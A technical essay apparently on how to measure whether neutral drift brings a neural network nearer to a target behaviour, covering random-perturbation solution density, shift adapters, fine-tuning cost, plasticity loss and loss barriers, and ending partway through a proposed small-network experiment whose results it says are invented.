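To find out where dense neighbourhoods come from, Gan and Isola trained a small network to predict the next value of a one-dimensional signal. They then gave it the start of a straight line and tested how well 1,000 noisy copies continued it. The result depended on what the network had learned beforehand:

| Earlier training | Original network | Noisy copies |
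|---|---|---|
| None | fails | no good continuations |
| Waves, lines, sigmoid curves and other signals | unreliable | varied continuations, some of them good |
| Straight lines only | almost perfect | almost no room for improvement |

The untrained network needed more noise before its output changed visibly. Even then, none of the variations included a good continuation, so weak noise does not explain the failure.

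Solution density, as defined, can be near zero either because the target is far away or because the model has already reached it. The network trained only on lines already does the task, so hardly any copy can improve on it, and δ(m) is close to zero for any positive margin.

Learning produced all of these differences. The three small networks had different training histories, and the Qwen2.5 models differ in size and ability. Gan and Isola did not compare models that had drifted apart at the same training loss, so their results do not show whether neutral drift can change a neighbourhood at all. The results do show that neighbourhoods can differ enormously, which the hypothesis requires.

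### Adaptation as a constant push

Random noise can make a model better at mathematics. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* that this happens because pretraining already gives the model the ability, and adapting it to a task mostly means pushing its internal activity in one fixed direction.

They trained low-rank adapters (LoRA) on 18 language models and compared each model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, before and after. For an input x, the change in a hidden state is

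h_adapted(x) − h_base(x) = c + v(x)

where c is the average change over all inputs and v(x) is the remainder, which averages zero. On 17 tasks that test knowledge and reasoning, c accounted for 83% of the mean squared length of the change. Replacing everything the adapter adds with its average preserved 85% of the gain in accuracy. Removing the average instead preserved 61%, so the constant part is enough for most of the gain but is not the only route to it.

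Gröger and colleagues then trained the constant directly. Their shift adapter adds one vector to the hidden state at each layer. The vector is the same for every input, so the original network has to compute whatever makes one answer differ from another. Mean accuracy on the 17 tasks was 0.746 with the shift adapter, 0.745 with LoRA and 0.620 for the original models. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the shift adapter had about 40,000 trainable parameters, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA.

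This ability develops during pretraining. After OLMo-2-7B had trained on 9 billion tokens, LoRA could make it answer in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, but a shift adapter worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter worked for 38 to 41. Two checkpoints can therefore differ greatly in what a shift adapter can make them do, but here too the difference came from learning.

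A constant push also has limits. Gröger and colleagues tested models on six rules for choosing one of three answers based on a list of made-up words. Shift adapters learned the rules that depended on the first letter or the number of words, scoring between 70% and 100% on new lists. They stayed near chance on rules that depended on the number of letters or vowels.

The team could predict these results from the original model. They trained a linear readout, a simple classifier on the model's hidden states, to give the answer under each rule. Across 24 combinations of rule and model, the readout's accuracy correlated at 0.98 with the shift adapter's. A drift experiment could use such a readout as an additional measure that takes little compute. If the readout recovers the information needed for the target from the drifted models but not from the controls, drift has added something the undrifted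 model lacked.

A shift adapter's success does not prove that the model had already learned the behaviour, though. Gröger and colleagues also tested two arbitrary maps that a model cannot have learned in pretraining: a cipher that replaces the first letter of the input, and a lookup table that assigns a word to each letter of the alphabet. With only its constant part, LoRA kept 84% of its gain on the cipher and 64% on the lookup table. But a shift adapter trained directly on these maps was correct on 80% of new inputs for the cipher and 86% for the lookup table. A constant vector can evidently store a small table if the model can already use one.

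### Where random search finds experts

By this account, a noisy copy succeeds when the noise happens to push its hidden states into the region that produces the behaviour, so wider regions should be easier to hit. To measure a region's width, Gröger and colleagues rotated a trained shift and changed its length, then recorded the share of angle and length combinations that kept at least half the gain. In the median case, the shift kept at least half the gain when they made it 0.61 to 1.86 times as long, or rotated it by up to 50 degrees.

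They then made 300 randomly perturbed copies of each model at each noise level, scored them on 32 questions, and rescored the best 20 on 64 new ones. A copy counted as an expert if it gained at least 10 percentage points on the new questions and still wrote fluently.

On GSM8K, the search found experts in 12 of the 18 models, but the evidence is strong in only eight. In those eight, 12% to 87% of the rescored copies were experts. In the other ten, the share was at most 3%, which could be due to chance. Suppose a noisy copy is no better than the original but changes 16 of the 64 answers, each equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It will pass the test about 4% of the time.

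The search rarely found experts in other behaviours, with only 12 successes among 162 combinations of nine behaviours and 18 models. All 12 were for repeating the input, repeating it under a stated condition, or answering in bullet points. The search found experts in 17% of the combinations with the widest regions and in none of the quarter with the narrowest. It found none for the three behaviours with the narrowest regions, which were answering in French, as a pirate and as a grumpy critic.

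This fits the explanation, but the scoring may have contributed. For those three behaviours, the score was the overlap in wording with a reference answer, so a copy could answer in good French and still score poorly. For the grumpy critic, a noisy copy had to gain 0.10 on this score to count as an expert, when even a fully trained shift gained only 0.19. The density could also be small rather than zero, because even a faultless test that finds no success in 300 copies only shows that the density is probably below 1%.

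None of the listed experts is for the cipher or the lookup table either. An arbitrary map can therefore serve as a negative control for random perturbation, but it is a poor one for fine-tuning, since a shift adapter learns the same maps from 400 examples. Because a target can be almost impossible to hit at random yet learnable from a few hundred examples, an experiment that uses only one of these measures may miss a change in the other.

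Random experts and trained models also reach their results in partly different ways. Gröger and colleagues concluded that 328 GSM8K experts and a trained shift adapter arrive at the same state, but the changes in their hidden states had a median cosine of only 0.23. A shift adapter trained on an expert's answers retained 48% of the improvement, compared with 92% for one trained on the original adapter's answers. Random noise therefore seems to have some effects that the trained adapter does not.

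### Neighbourhoods of evolved networks

*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* uses a similar measure to compare agents trained on a series of control tasks. The experimenters perturbed each layer's weights in a random direction, by a set fraction of the weight vector's length. They defined the width of the neighbourhood as the fraction at which half the perturbed agents could no longer do the task. Evolution strategies produced the widest neighbourhoods, and PPO, a common gradient-based method, produced much narrower ones.

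They also measured the share of perturbed agents that could do both the current task and the next one, which is closer to a measure of nearness. Methods with a larger share tended to balance learning new tasks and remembering old ones better. The share depends on how the two tasks are related as well as on the agent, so it is only useful for comparing agents on the same pair of tasks.

The study found that weight drift did not correlate with plasticity loss, but this has little bearing on neutral drift because the study measured drift as growth in the typical size of the weights, not as distance travelled along a neutral set. Weights could grow by orders of magnitude under the genetic algorithm, which copies and mutates the best networks, yet this method was the best at learning new tasks.

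Spreading a population out helped its best member more than its average. On a hard exploration task, a genetic algorithm that rewarded novel behaviour found the new solution after 57% of task changes, compared with 11% for the ordinary version. A network with the population's average weights did not show this improvement. The result fits the geometry of drift, in which a few runs may get close to a target while the typical run does not. However, rewarding novelty is a form of selection, so the population was not drifting neutrally.

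Random directions can also misrepresent what training would find. The experimenters repeated the measurement along the updates that each gradient-based method made. PPO's neighbourhood was as narrow along these updates as in random directions, but for a variant that resets inactive neurons, it was about twice as wide.

### What can distort the measure

A low starting score makes improvement easier. Suppose that a drifted model shows the target behaviour 10% of the time and a control shows it 30% of the time. With a margin of five points, a copy of the drifted model has to reach only 15%, while a copy of the control has to reach 35%. The drifted model could have the higher density even though it is further from showing the behaviour reliably. The experimenter can avoid this by counting the copies that reach a fixed score c:

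δ_c = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ c]

Both arms must then meet the same criterion. This also solves the problem of the network trained on straight lines, because copies of a model that already shows the behaviour now count as successes.

An apparent gain in ability may only be a change in formatting. Gan and Isola broke down the gain on GSM8K from a vote among 50 selected copies of a 3-billion-parameter model. About 19.0 percentage points came from questions that the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong, so more than half of the gain did not come from better mathematics. A checker that accepts any clear statement of the answer removes most of this problem. For a behaviour such as speaking French, it is better to test directly for the language than to compare the wording with a reference.

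Picking the best copy inflates its score. If 5,000 copies all have a true accuracy of 50%, and each answers 200 questions independently, the luckiest will score about 63%. Real copies make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. Gröger and colleagues rescored the selected copies on new questions to correct for this. The neuroevolution study avoided selection by scoring a network with the population's average weights instead of the best member.

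Chance can inflate the measured density even without selection. Suppose no copy is better than the original, but each changes 40 of the 200 answers between right and wrong, with either direction equally likely. About 8% of copies will appear to gain at least five points, giving a measured density of 0.08 when the true value is zero. Using more questions reduces this error. Testing copies with no noise added to their weights can show how much of the error comes from randomness in the model's answers, but not how much comes from the choice of questions.

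Rescaling the weights changes how much noise of a given σ alters the network's function. For example, suppose a unit multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. With both weights equal to 1, noise of 0.1 in each changes the product by about 0.14. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, the unit computes the same function, but the same noise changes the product by about 1.0. Drift tends to lengthen weight vectors, so the two arms could differ because of weight scale alone. Setting the noise in proportion to the length of each layer's weights, as in the neuroevolution study, corrects for rescaling whole layers. If individual units have different scales, the experimenter can adjust the noise for each unit instead.

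The last problem is that a drifted model may be more sensitive to noise in general. Its perturbed copies would then vary more and show more behaviours of every kind. Gröger and colleagues set their noise levels by how far the noise moved the hidden states, which makes models more comparable. Another option is to adjust σ until the noise changes each model's output probabilities on ordinary text by the same amount. This test also needs the comparison with unrelated behaviours, using ones that are as rare at baseline as the target behaviour.

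No adjustment is perfect, because drift might bring a model nearer to a target by making the relevant part of the network more sensitive, so it makes sense to report the density both at a fixed σ and after matching the disturbance. If the drifted model looks nearer only at a fixed σ, sensitivity or rescaling is the more likely cause.

### Targets too rare to sample

Random sampling cannot measure very low densities. If none of 5,000 copies succeeds, the density could still be as high as about 0.0006, by the same calculation as for failed training runs. With 200 questions per copy, even this bound requires a million answers for each model.

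Comparing two models is even harder. If their true densities are 0.001 and 0.002, an experimenter would need about 23,000 copies of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. An experimenter would learn a lot about those two models from these copies, but learning about drift in general would still require many branches and parents.

Random perturbation can miss a narrow target even when the model has already reached it. Suppose a behaviour requires each of ten independent quantities to stay within half a noise standard deviation of its ideal value, and the model starts with all ten exactly right. A noisy copy satisfies each condition with probability 0.383 and all ten with probability 0.383¹⁰, or about 0.00007. Most searches with 5,000 copies would find nothing. Smaller noise would reveal that the model is already there, so the experimenter should plot the density over a range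 of noise levels.

For rarer targets, the experimenter can split the search into stages. In the first stage, she keeps the best tenth of the copies, and the lowest score among them becomes the threshold. In the next, she makes small random changes to the survivors, rejects any change that drops the score below that threshold, and again keeps the best tenth. The estimated density is the product of the shares that survive, so six stages of a tenth each give one in a million. This needs thousands of copies instead of millions, but the changes must explore the whole region above each threshold and preserve the original Gaussian distribution within it. The score must also rise gradually on the way to the target, which it does not do for a large parity.

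Importance sampling aims the noise at the target and then corrects for having aimed. Instead of centring the noise on zero, the experimenter centres it on a displacement μ, such as the change produced by a little fine-tuning. Each successful draw then counts with weight

w = exp(−μ·ε/σ² + ‖μ‖²/(2σ²))

and the density is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of draws. Take a target whose boundary is a plane five standard deviations away, which ordinary noise crosses about 3 times in 10 million. If μ reaches exactly to the plane, about half the draws succeed, and 5,000 of them are enough to estimate the density with a standard error of about 3%. The danger is that most of the target region may lie somewhere else. The draws will then almost never reach it, and the estimate will be too low without any warning.

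Another approach estimates the volume of the target region from the inside. It starts from an anchor, which is a model that already shows the behaviour. The experimenter picks a random direction u and moves outwards until the behaviour disappears, at a distance r(u). After repeating this for many directions, the volume is

V = V_d × E[r(u)^d]

where d is the number of parameters and V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. In two dimensions, this amounts to adding up thin slices of a pie, each with an area proportional to the square of its length.

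The exponent d makes the average very hard to estimate. With only 1,000 parameters, a direction in which the region extends 10% further contributes 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴¹, times as much. A few rare directions in which the region extends far can account for nearly all of the volume. A random sample will almost certainly miss them, so the estimate is usually too low. Sampling flat directions more often, and weighting the samples to correct for this, reduces the error. The experimenter can find flat directions by estimating curvature.

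The formula also assumes that each line from the anchor leaves the region only once. It covers only the part of the region visible from the anchor, so it misses separate regions that produce the same behaviour. Most importantly, a large target region may still be far from the model. To convert volume into solution density, the experimenter has to weight each point in the region by the probability that noise centred on the model would land there.

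This method also needs an anchor, which the experimenter usually has to find by fine-tuning. If fine-tuning takes the drifted and undrifted models to different parts of the target region, the estimates may differ because of the anchors rather than where the models started. Using several anchors for each model, and measuring both arms from all of them, makes that error less likely.

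## Measuring nearness by further training and by paths between models

Another way to measure how near a branch is to the target is to train a copy of it on examples of the target behaviour and record how much training it needs. The experimenter then discards the copy, leaving the branch unchanged. Training can find narrow targets that random noise would almost never hit, but the amount of training needed also depends on how well the model learns in general.

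### Five ways to count the cost

The experimenter first sets a pass mark, which is the level of the target behaviour that the probe must reach on held-out examples. There are then at least five costs to record:

- Steps: the number of updates before the probe passes.
- Examples: the smallest number of distinct examples from which the probe can learn to pass, however often it sees each one.
- Accumulated loss: the total amount by which the loss exceeds the pass mark along the way.
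- Output divergence: how much the probe's answers have changed, for instance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence on a fixed set of inputs.
- Displacement: the distance between the weights before and after.

If Lᵢ is the loss on the target just before update i, and ε is the loss that counts as a pass, the accumulated loss is

S = Σ max(0, Lᵢ − ε)

The second and third measures come from *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020), which defines them for small networks trained on top of fixed representations of the data. The same definitions also work when the whole model trains. Counting examples takes the most compute, because the experimenter has to train a fresh copy on 25 examples, another on 50, another on 100, and so on until one passes.

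These measures can disagree about which of two models is nearer. Suppose the pass mark is a loss of 0.5:

| Updates so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of model A | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Loss of model B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Model B passes after three steps and model A after five, so B is nearer by step count. But A is nearer by accumulated loss, which is 2.5 for A and 4.5 for B. If the pass mark were 1.0, A would pass after one step and be nearer by both measures.

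Whitney and colleagues compare two representations for predicting the parity of d inputs. One contains only a noisy copy of the answer, which is right most of the time, and the other contains the raw inputs. The noisy copy gives better predictions when there are few training examples, but the raw inputs are better with many more than d examples, because an algorithm that solves linear equations can then recover the rule exactly. Either representation could look better in a comparison at a single dataset size, so it is safer to fix the pass mark and publish the whole learning curve.

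Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a related measure that needs no pass mark. For each example, they take the loss just before the model trains on it and subtract the final model's average loss on test data. The sum over all examples estimates how much useful information the model absorbed. They want to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability the model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. Scores before fine-tuning can't always show this difference, because two models can have the same score when only one has the ability.

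A low value on this measure does not always mean that a model is near the target. A model whose loss starts at 2.0 and never improves has absorbed nothing, so its total is zero. A fixed pass mark avoids this problem because that model fails it. Donoway and colleagues also point out that the total depends on the training algorithm and the order of the examples, so both arms should use the same algorithm and order. Some of the early loss may come from learning the answer format, which is a reason to choose a target whose format the model already uses.

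Output divergence and displacement can also rank solutions in opposite orders. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on Countdown with evolution strategies and, separately, with GRPO. Its answers on that task diverged from the original model's by 0.21 with evolution strategies and 0.38 with GRPO, and the ranges over three seeds did not overlap. The evolution-strategies solution is therefore nearer by output divergence, although its weights moved 87 times as far as the GRPO solution's. Both measures thus depend on the training method as well as on the starting model.

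### Using gradient descent to reach the unreachable

These measures look circular because the experimenter uses gradient descent to find out how near a network is to targets that, by hypothesis, gradient descent cannot reach.

A target is unreachable if training on the original objective does not reach it within the budget. The probe can still reach it because it trains on direct examples of the target. If the probe also used the original objective, the undrifted model would never pass within the budget, and we could not compare how much training the drifted and undrifted models need.

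The earlier example of a missing cue shows the difference. The original data give no gradient for the weight w, which has to exceed 1 for the target behaviour to appear. The probe trains on examples with the cue on and a target response of 2. With a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss, each step moves w a tenth of the remaining way to 2. The target behaviour appears after seven steps if w starts at 0, but after only one if w starts at 0.9.

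Saving six steps matters only if later training gives a signal towards the target, perhaps because a new training stage contains relevant examples or because somebody deliberately trains for the behaviour. To measure how strong that signal must be, the experimenter can mix a small share of target examples into the original data and raise the share until the model passes. If the drifted model passes at a share of 0.1% and the control only at 1%, drift has made accidental discovery more plausible.

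Direct examples may also teach the behaviour from scratch. As the previous section described, a shift adapter can learn an arbitrary lookup table from 400 examples. When the examples supply nearly all the information needed to learn the behaviour, the starting point hardly matters, and the probe will show little difference between the arms even if drift has moved one of them a long way.

Direct examples are not enough for some targets, such as a large parity, which gives gradient descent almost no signal even when every training example has the right label. All the probes then run out of budget. The experimenter should record these runs as failures and compare the share of runs that passed in each arm. Averaging only the successful runs would hide the difference between arms, and entering the budget as the amount of training a failed run needed would understate it.

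Reaching a goal with little fine-tuning also does not show that neutral drift could have covered the remaining distance, because fine-tuning, unlike neutral drift, can pass through parameter settings that perform badly on the original task.

### Models that have become worse at learning

A drifted model that needs more training than its control may be further from the target, or it may have lost plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of image classification tasks, each with two kinds of object to tell apart. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly in early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear model or worse, whatever the learning rate.

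In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues gave a network five new classes at a time and compared it with fresh networks trained from scratch on the same classes. The earlier training helped at first, but by 100 classes the network's accuracy was 5% lower than a fresh network's. A fresh network is also a useful control for a drift experiment, because if the drifted network does worse than the fresh one on the same target, the target's difficulty cannot be the reason.

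Plasticity can also bias an experiment in favour of drift. Dohare and colleagues found that random changes to the weights help to preserve plasticity. One method that worked, Shrink and Perturb, shrinks the weights slightly and adds a little noise at each step. A drift arm with injected noise receives similar noise without the shrinking, so it might remain better at learning than the control arm. It would then look nearer to every target.

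Most of the early evidence came from small networks and artificial sequences of tasks. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained the models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which the model had never seen, and added up the validation loss during this training. They then discarded the copy and continued training the original.

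Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest got worse right after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters improved until the seventh. Three models also got worse when they trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages, so long training can reduce plasticity even if the task never changes. Drift experiments keep a model on one task for a long time, so they may reduce its plasticity too.

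The effects were small. For the largest model, the total loss during the Vietnamese test fell by just over 1.5% before it began to rise. Measuring only the loss above a pass mark would make such differences easier to see. If two models average losses of 3.00 and 3.03, their totals differ by 1%, but with a pass mark of 2.90 they exceed it by 0.10 and 0.13, a difference of 30%.

The language a model learned last also affected the result. Models learned Vietnamese better just after English and worse just after Japanese. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues therefore compared only measurements that followed languages with similar effects. Branches in a drift experiment should likewise finish training on the same data.

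Nobody has found an internal measurement that can replace the direct test. In the language models, neither the average size of the weights nor the share of inactive units tracked plasticity reliably. One model kept getting better at learning Vietnamese while its weights grew, and another began to get worse shortly before its weights started to shrink. In a model with 12 million parameters, the share of inactive units did not rise after the fifth cycle, even though the model was still losing plasticity and had lost the most of the three that the researchers examined closely.

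How abruptly training switches to the new task also matters. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* reports that small networks kept nearly perfect accuracy when each task turned into the next in steps of 2%, but their accuracy collapsed when the same tasks changed abruptly. A drifted model may therefore seem far from the target only because the probe switches abruptly to new data. Repeating some probes with a gradually rising share of target examples would test this.

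### Sensitivity and the probe's learning rate

Longer training can also make a model easier to damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of the billion-parameter model OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens then did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning. They did not see this decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens.

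Because the checkpoints came from a single run, they had different learning rates as well as different amounts of training. To remove this confound, Springer and colleagues trained separate small models on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of each run. They then added random noise of the same size to each model, which damaged predictions more in models that had trained longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also damaged these models' predictions of ordinary text more.

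They explain this with a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its task one at a time. Noise along a feature the network has not yet learned does little harm. Each new feature adds another direction in which noise can do damage, and later features tend to be weaker, so the harm eventually exceeds the benefit of learning them.

Each update changes a sensitive model's behaviour more, so the model may look nearer to a target because it reaches the pass mark sooner, or further away because it loses abilities that the target requires. This is another reason to train both arms for the same number of steps. The experimenter should also measure the original loss after fine-tuning and report separately the probes that passed without raising it much.

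The effect of sensitivity depends on the learning rate, so changing the rate can reverse which of two models gets closer to the target in fewer steps. Suppose models P and Q are equally far from the lowest point of the target loss, but the curvature is 1 for P and 4 for Q. At a learning rate of 0.1, the remaining distance shrinks by 10% per step for P and 40% for Q, so P takes seven steps to halve it and Q takes two. At a learning rate of 0.6, P more than halves the distance in one step, while Q overshoots the lowest point and ends up farther from it with every step.

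Tuning the learning rate for each arm removes some of this bias. In the small models, tuning sometimes prevented the decline, because models with more pretraining could use a lower rate. But a lower rate also limited how much they learned, and on two of six datasets the models still eventually got worse at the fine-tuning task itself with longer pretraining. A sensible procedure is to try the same range of rates in both arms, choose the best rate for each on spare branches, and check that neither best rate is at the end of the range. The experimenter can then report how much further training each arm needed at its best rate and at one rate common to both.

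### Leftover optimiser state and longer weights

If the probe starts with Adam's running averages of recent gradients and their squares from earlier training, its first steps can be far too large or too small. Suppose the old gradients for a weight were typically 0.001 in size and varied in sign, and the new ones are all 0.1. With common decay rates (0.9 for the average gradient and 0.999 for the average square), Adam's first update is about three times the learning rate, and later updates rise to more than six times the learning rate. A fresh optimiser would make updates equal to the learning rate throughout.

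This would bias a comparison between small and large batches, because large batches give less noisy gradients and leave smaller running averages behind. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimiser before each task and then raised the learning rate gradually from zero. A drift experiment should do the same for every probe.

The length of the weight vectors causes a similar problem. Suppose a weight vector of length 1 feeds into a normalisation layer, and drift adds a displacement of length 0.5 at right angles to it, increasing its length to √1.25, or about 1.12. Each SGD step turns the weights through an angle proportional to 1/‖w‖², so it now turns them 20% less, and the probe needs about 25% more steps for the same rotation. Before fine-tuning, the experimenter can shrink these vectors back to their original length, which does not change the function when a normalisation layer follows.

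Weight decay, which controls this length, also has a large effect on fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained a billion-parameter model with three strengths of weight decay. The validation loss was 2.609 at the standard strength of 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the two models with stronger weight decay did noticeably better than the standard one, despite their higher validation loss.

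With stronger weight decay, the models had smaller weights and overfitted their training data less, and simple classifiers could predict a text's topic and sentiment more accurately from the models' internal representations. Rescaling the weights afterwards would not undo the differences in overfitting and representations, which is another reason to keep weight decay the same in both arms.

### Separating one target from learning in general

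Han and colleagues found that weight decay helped on twelve tasks, from answering medical questions to giving less harmful answers. Anyone who had measured only the medical questions might have concluded that weight decay brings a model nearer to medicine in particular. Researchers studying drift could make the same mistake, and can avoid it by measuring how much further training a model needs to reach each of several unrelated targets.

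In an invented experiment, the control and drifted models might need these numbers of examples:

| Target | Control | Drifted, if learning improved in general | Drifted, if only the main target came nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | 800 | 600 | 600 |
| Unrelated rule | 400 | 300 | 410 |
| Unrelated writing style | 1,000 | 760 | 980 |
| Two swapped labels | 200 | 150 | 200 |

The main target takes 25% fewer examples in both cases. In the first, the unrelated targets also take about 25% fewer, so there is no sign that drift brought the network closer to the main target in particular. In the second, the number of examples the unrelated targets need hardly changes, so the reduction is specific to the main target. The experimenter can summarize this in one number by taking the ratio of examples needed (drifted over control) for each target, then dividing the main target's ratio by the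 geometric mean of the unrelated targets' ratios. This gives about 1.00 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

The unrelated targets should be about as hard as the main one, because plasticity loss may affect hard targets more than easy ones. Using many unrelated targets also allows a simple test. If the main target is no different from 20 unrelated ones, it will show the largest saving in only about 1 in 21 experiments.

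### Loss barriers

Two models can also be compared by looking at the loss between them. On a straight path from θ_A to θ_B, the loss barrier is

B = max [L((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) − (1 − t)L(θ_A) − tL(θ_B)]

where t runs from 0 to 1. If the two ends have losses of 0.40 and 0.60 and the loss halfway is 0.80, the rise at that point is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The barrier is the largest such rise anywhere on the path.

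Suppose θ_B shows the target behaviour and has the same training loss as θ_A. If the training loss stays level along the whole path from θ_A to θ_B, then θ_B belongs to the neutral set of θ_A, and neutral drift could in principle reach it. If the loss on the target behaviour falls steadily along the path, fine-tuning has a slope to follow. A path can have either property without the other, so it matters which loss one uses.

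A high barrier on a straight path does not mean that the models are separate. Take the loss

L(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)²

which is zero on a circle of radius 1. The straight path from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) goes through the centre, where the loss is 1, while a path round the circle has no barrier at all. To find a curved path in a real network, one can place a few movable points between the two models and use gradient descent to lower the loss along the path through them, while the ends stay fixed.

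Because of this flexibility, curved paths can show whether a target lies in the neutral set, but not whether drift brought the model nearer to it. Neutral drift follows a path on which the training loss stays within the tolerance τ. A path from the undrifted model can follow that drift to the drifted model and then continue along any route from there to the target. The lowest peak in loss that a curved path to the target has to cross is therefore the same for both models, to within τ. If an experiment finds a larger difference, the search for paths was probably incomplete.

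### Matching permuted neurons

Some barriers separate networks that compute exactly the same function. For example, a network with two ReLU units and output ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x) computes the absolute value of x when its weights are (1, −1). It computes the same function with weights (−1, 1), because this only swaps the two units. Halfway between these two settings, both weights are zero, so the output is zero for every x.

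Before measuring the barrier, the experimenter therefore has to match the neurons. In each layer, she reorders one network's neurons to make their weights or activations as similar as possible to the other's. A layer with 512 neurons has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders, but standard algorithms can quickly find the best match for one layer from a table of similarities between neurons. Because the order chosen for one layer affects the match in the next, matching a whole network usually gives only an approximate answer, and the experimenter can mistake a poor match for a barrier.

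Differences in scale can also create a false barrier. In the earlier example of a rescaled unit, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both multiply the input by 1, but their average, (5.5, 0.55), multiplies it by about 3. Branches of one parent mostly avoid these problems because they start with their neurons in the same order and at the same scale.

### Far apart with nothing in between

Two models can be far apart without a barrier between them. Hoy and colleagues measured accuracy at five evenly spaced points on a straight path between the evolution-strategies and GRPO solutions, including the two ends. They found no barrier: accuracy changed smoothly, and the models in between often did as well as those at the ends or better. Yet the two updates were almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.0001, and the solutions were about 87 apart after the first task.

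Hoy and colleagues explain that nearly all the difference between the solutions lies along directions that do not affect the task. The direction of a move therefore matters more than its length. Accuracy rose within a very short distance along the GRPO update, then fell quickly when they moved the model further. It changed much more gradually along the evolution-strategies update.

The measurement could have missed a barrier. Neighbouring points on the path were about 22 apart, so a narrow peak could lie between them. Accuracy can also stay level while the loss rises. Even a true lack of a barrier is weak evidence of nearness, because in a bowl-shaped region the loss on a straight path never rises above the line between the losses at its ends, however far apart the ends are.

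A barrier can also change while the distance stays the same. In the earlier example with two valleys, the model is in the left valley (x = −1), the target is in the right one (x = 1), and the ridge between them gets lower as y increases. The distance straight across the ridge is always 2, but the barrier falls from 1 at y = 0 to 0.04 at y = 4. If drift moves the model along the valley, measuring the barrier will reveal this change, but measuring displacement will not.

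### The choice of endpoint

A path has to end somewhere, so the experimenter needs a model that already shows the target behaviour. Usually she has to make one by fine-tuning, and her choice of starting model can decide the result. In the two-valley example, fine-tuning the undrifted model might produce an endpoint at (1, 0), while fine-tuning the drifted model might produce one at (1, 4):

| Starting model | To endpoint (1, 0) | To endpoint (1, 4) |
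|---|---|---|
| Undrifted, at (−1, 0) | distance 2.0, barrier 1.00 | distance 4.5, barrier 0.43 |
| Drifted, at (−1, 4) | distance 4.5, barrier 0.43 | distance 2.0, barrier 0.04 |

Each model is closer in distance to the endpoint made from it than to the other endpoint. The drifted model has the lower barrier to both endpoints, but how much lower depends on which endpoint is used. Measuring each model only against its own endpoint gives a barrier of 0.04 for the drifted model and 1.00 for the other, which makes drift look more important than it does when both models are measured against the same endpoint.

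The distance from a model to an endpoint depends on the method used to train the endpoint, as well as on the starting model. On Countdown, an endpoint trained with GRPO would be far nearer to the original model than an almost equally accurate one trained with evolution strategies. A fairer design is to train several endpoints from each arm and from their common parent, using more than one method, and measure the distance from every model to every endpoint. If a difference between the arms appears only when each arm is measured against its own endpoints, it may come from how those endpoints were trained.

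Each measure of nearness relies on an assumption that drift, or the training that accompanies it, can violate:

| Measure | What it assumes | Chief error |
|---|---|---|
| Solution density | random noise can reach the target without ruining the model | misses narrow targets |
| Shift adapter | one constant push can produce the behaviour | can teach a small table the model never knew |
| Linear readout | the model can use whatever a simple classifier can read | counts information the model does not use |
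| Probability of a chosen output | that output represents the behaviour | a more random model looks nearer |
| Fine-tuning steps | a step has the same effect in both arms | learning rate and curvature can reverse the order |
| Fine-tuning examples | the examples bring out the behaviour more than they teach it | plasticity loss looks like distance |
| Accumulated loss | the early loss reflects the behaviour itself | includes the cost of learning the format |
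| Output divergence | the chosen inputs cover the relevant changes | misses changes on other inputs |
| Displacement | equal distances have equal effects | counts movement along flat directions |
| Barrier on a straight path | the neurons match and the endpoint is typical | depends on how the endpoint was made |
| Barrier on a curved path | the search finds the lowest route | neutral drift cannot change the true value |

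## One experiment worked through from hypothesis to verdict

A network with about 25,000 weights is small enough to train hundreds of times, so it suits a first complete test. Nobody has run the experiment proposed below. Its settings are starting points for a pilot study, and all its results are invented.

The experiment tests whether drift at constant training loss makes a network more likely to learn a particular response to a cue it has never seen, once later training includes a few examples of that response.

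### The training task and the hidden rule

This experiment adapts a task introduced in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The input is a list of bits, each on or off. One control bit is on at a time, and it selects a subtask, which is to compute the parity of a particular group of task bits (whether an odd number of them are on). Networks in that paper learned each subtask abruptly after a plateau, so it is easy to tell when a network has learned them all.

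The network is the same size as one from Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, with 68 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and 25,602 parameters. The proposal divides the inputs as follows:

- 4 control bits, each of which selects its own group of 4 task bits
- 58 task bits, 42 of which belong to no group
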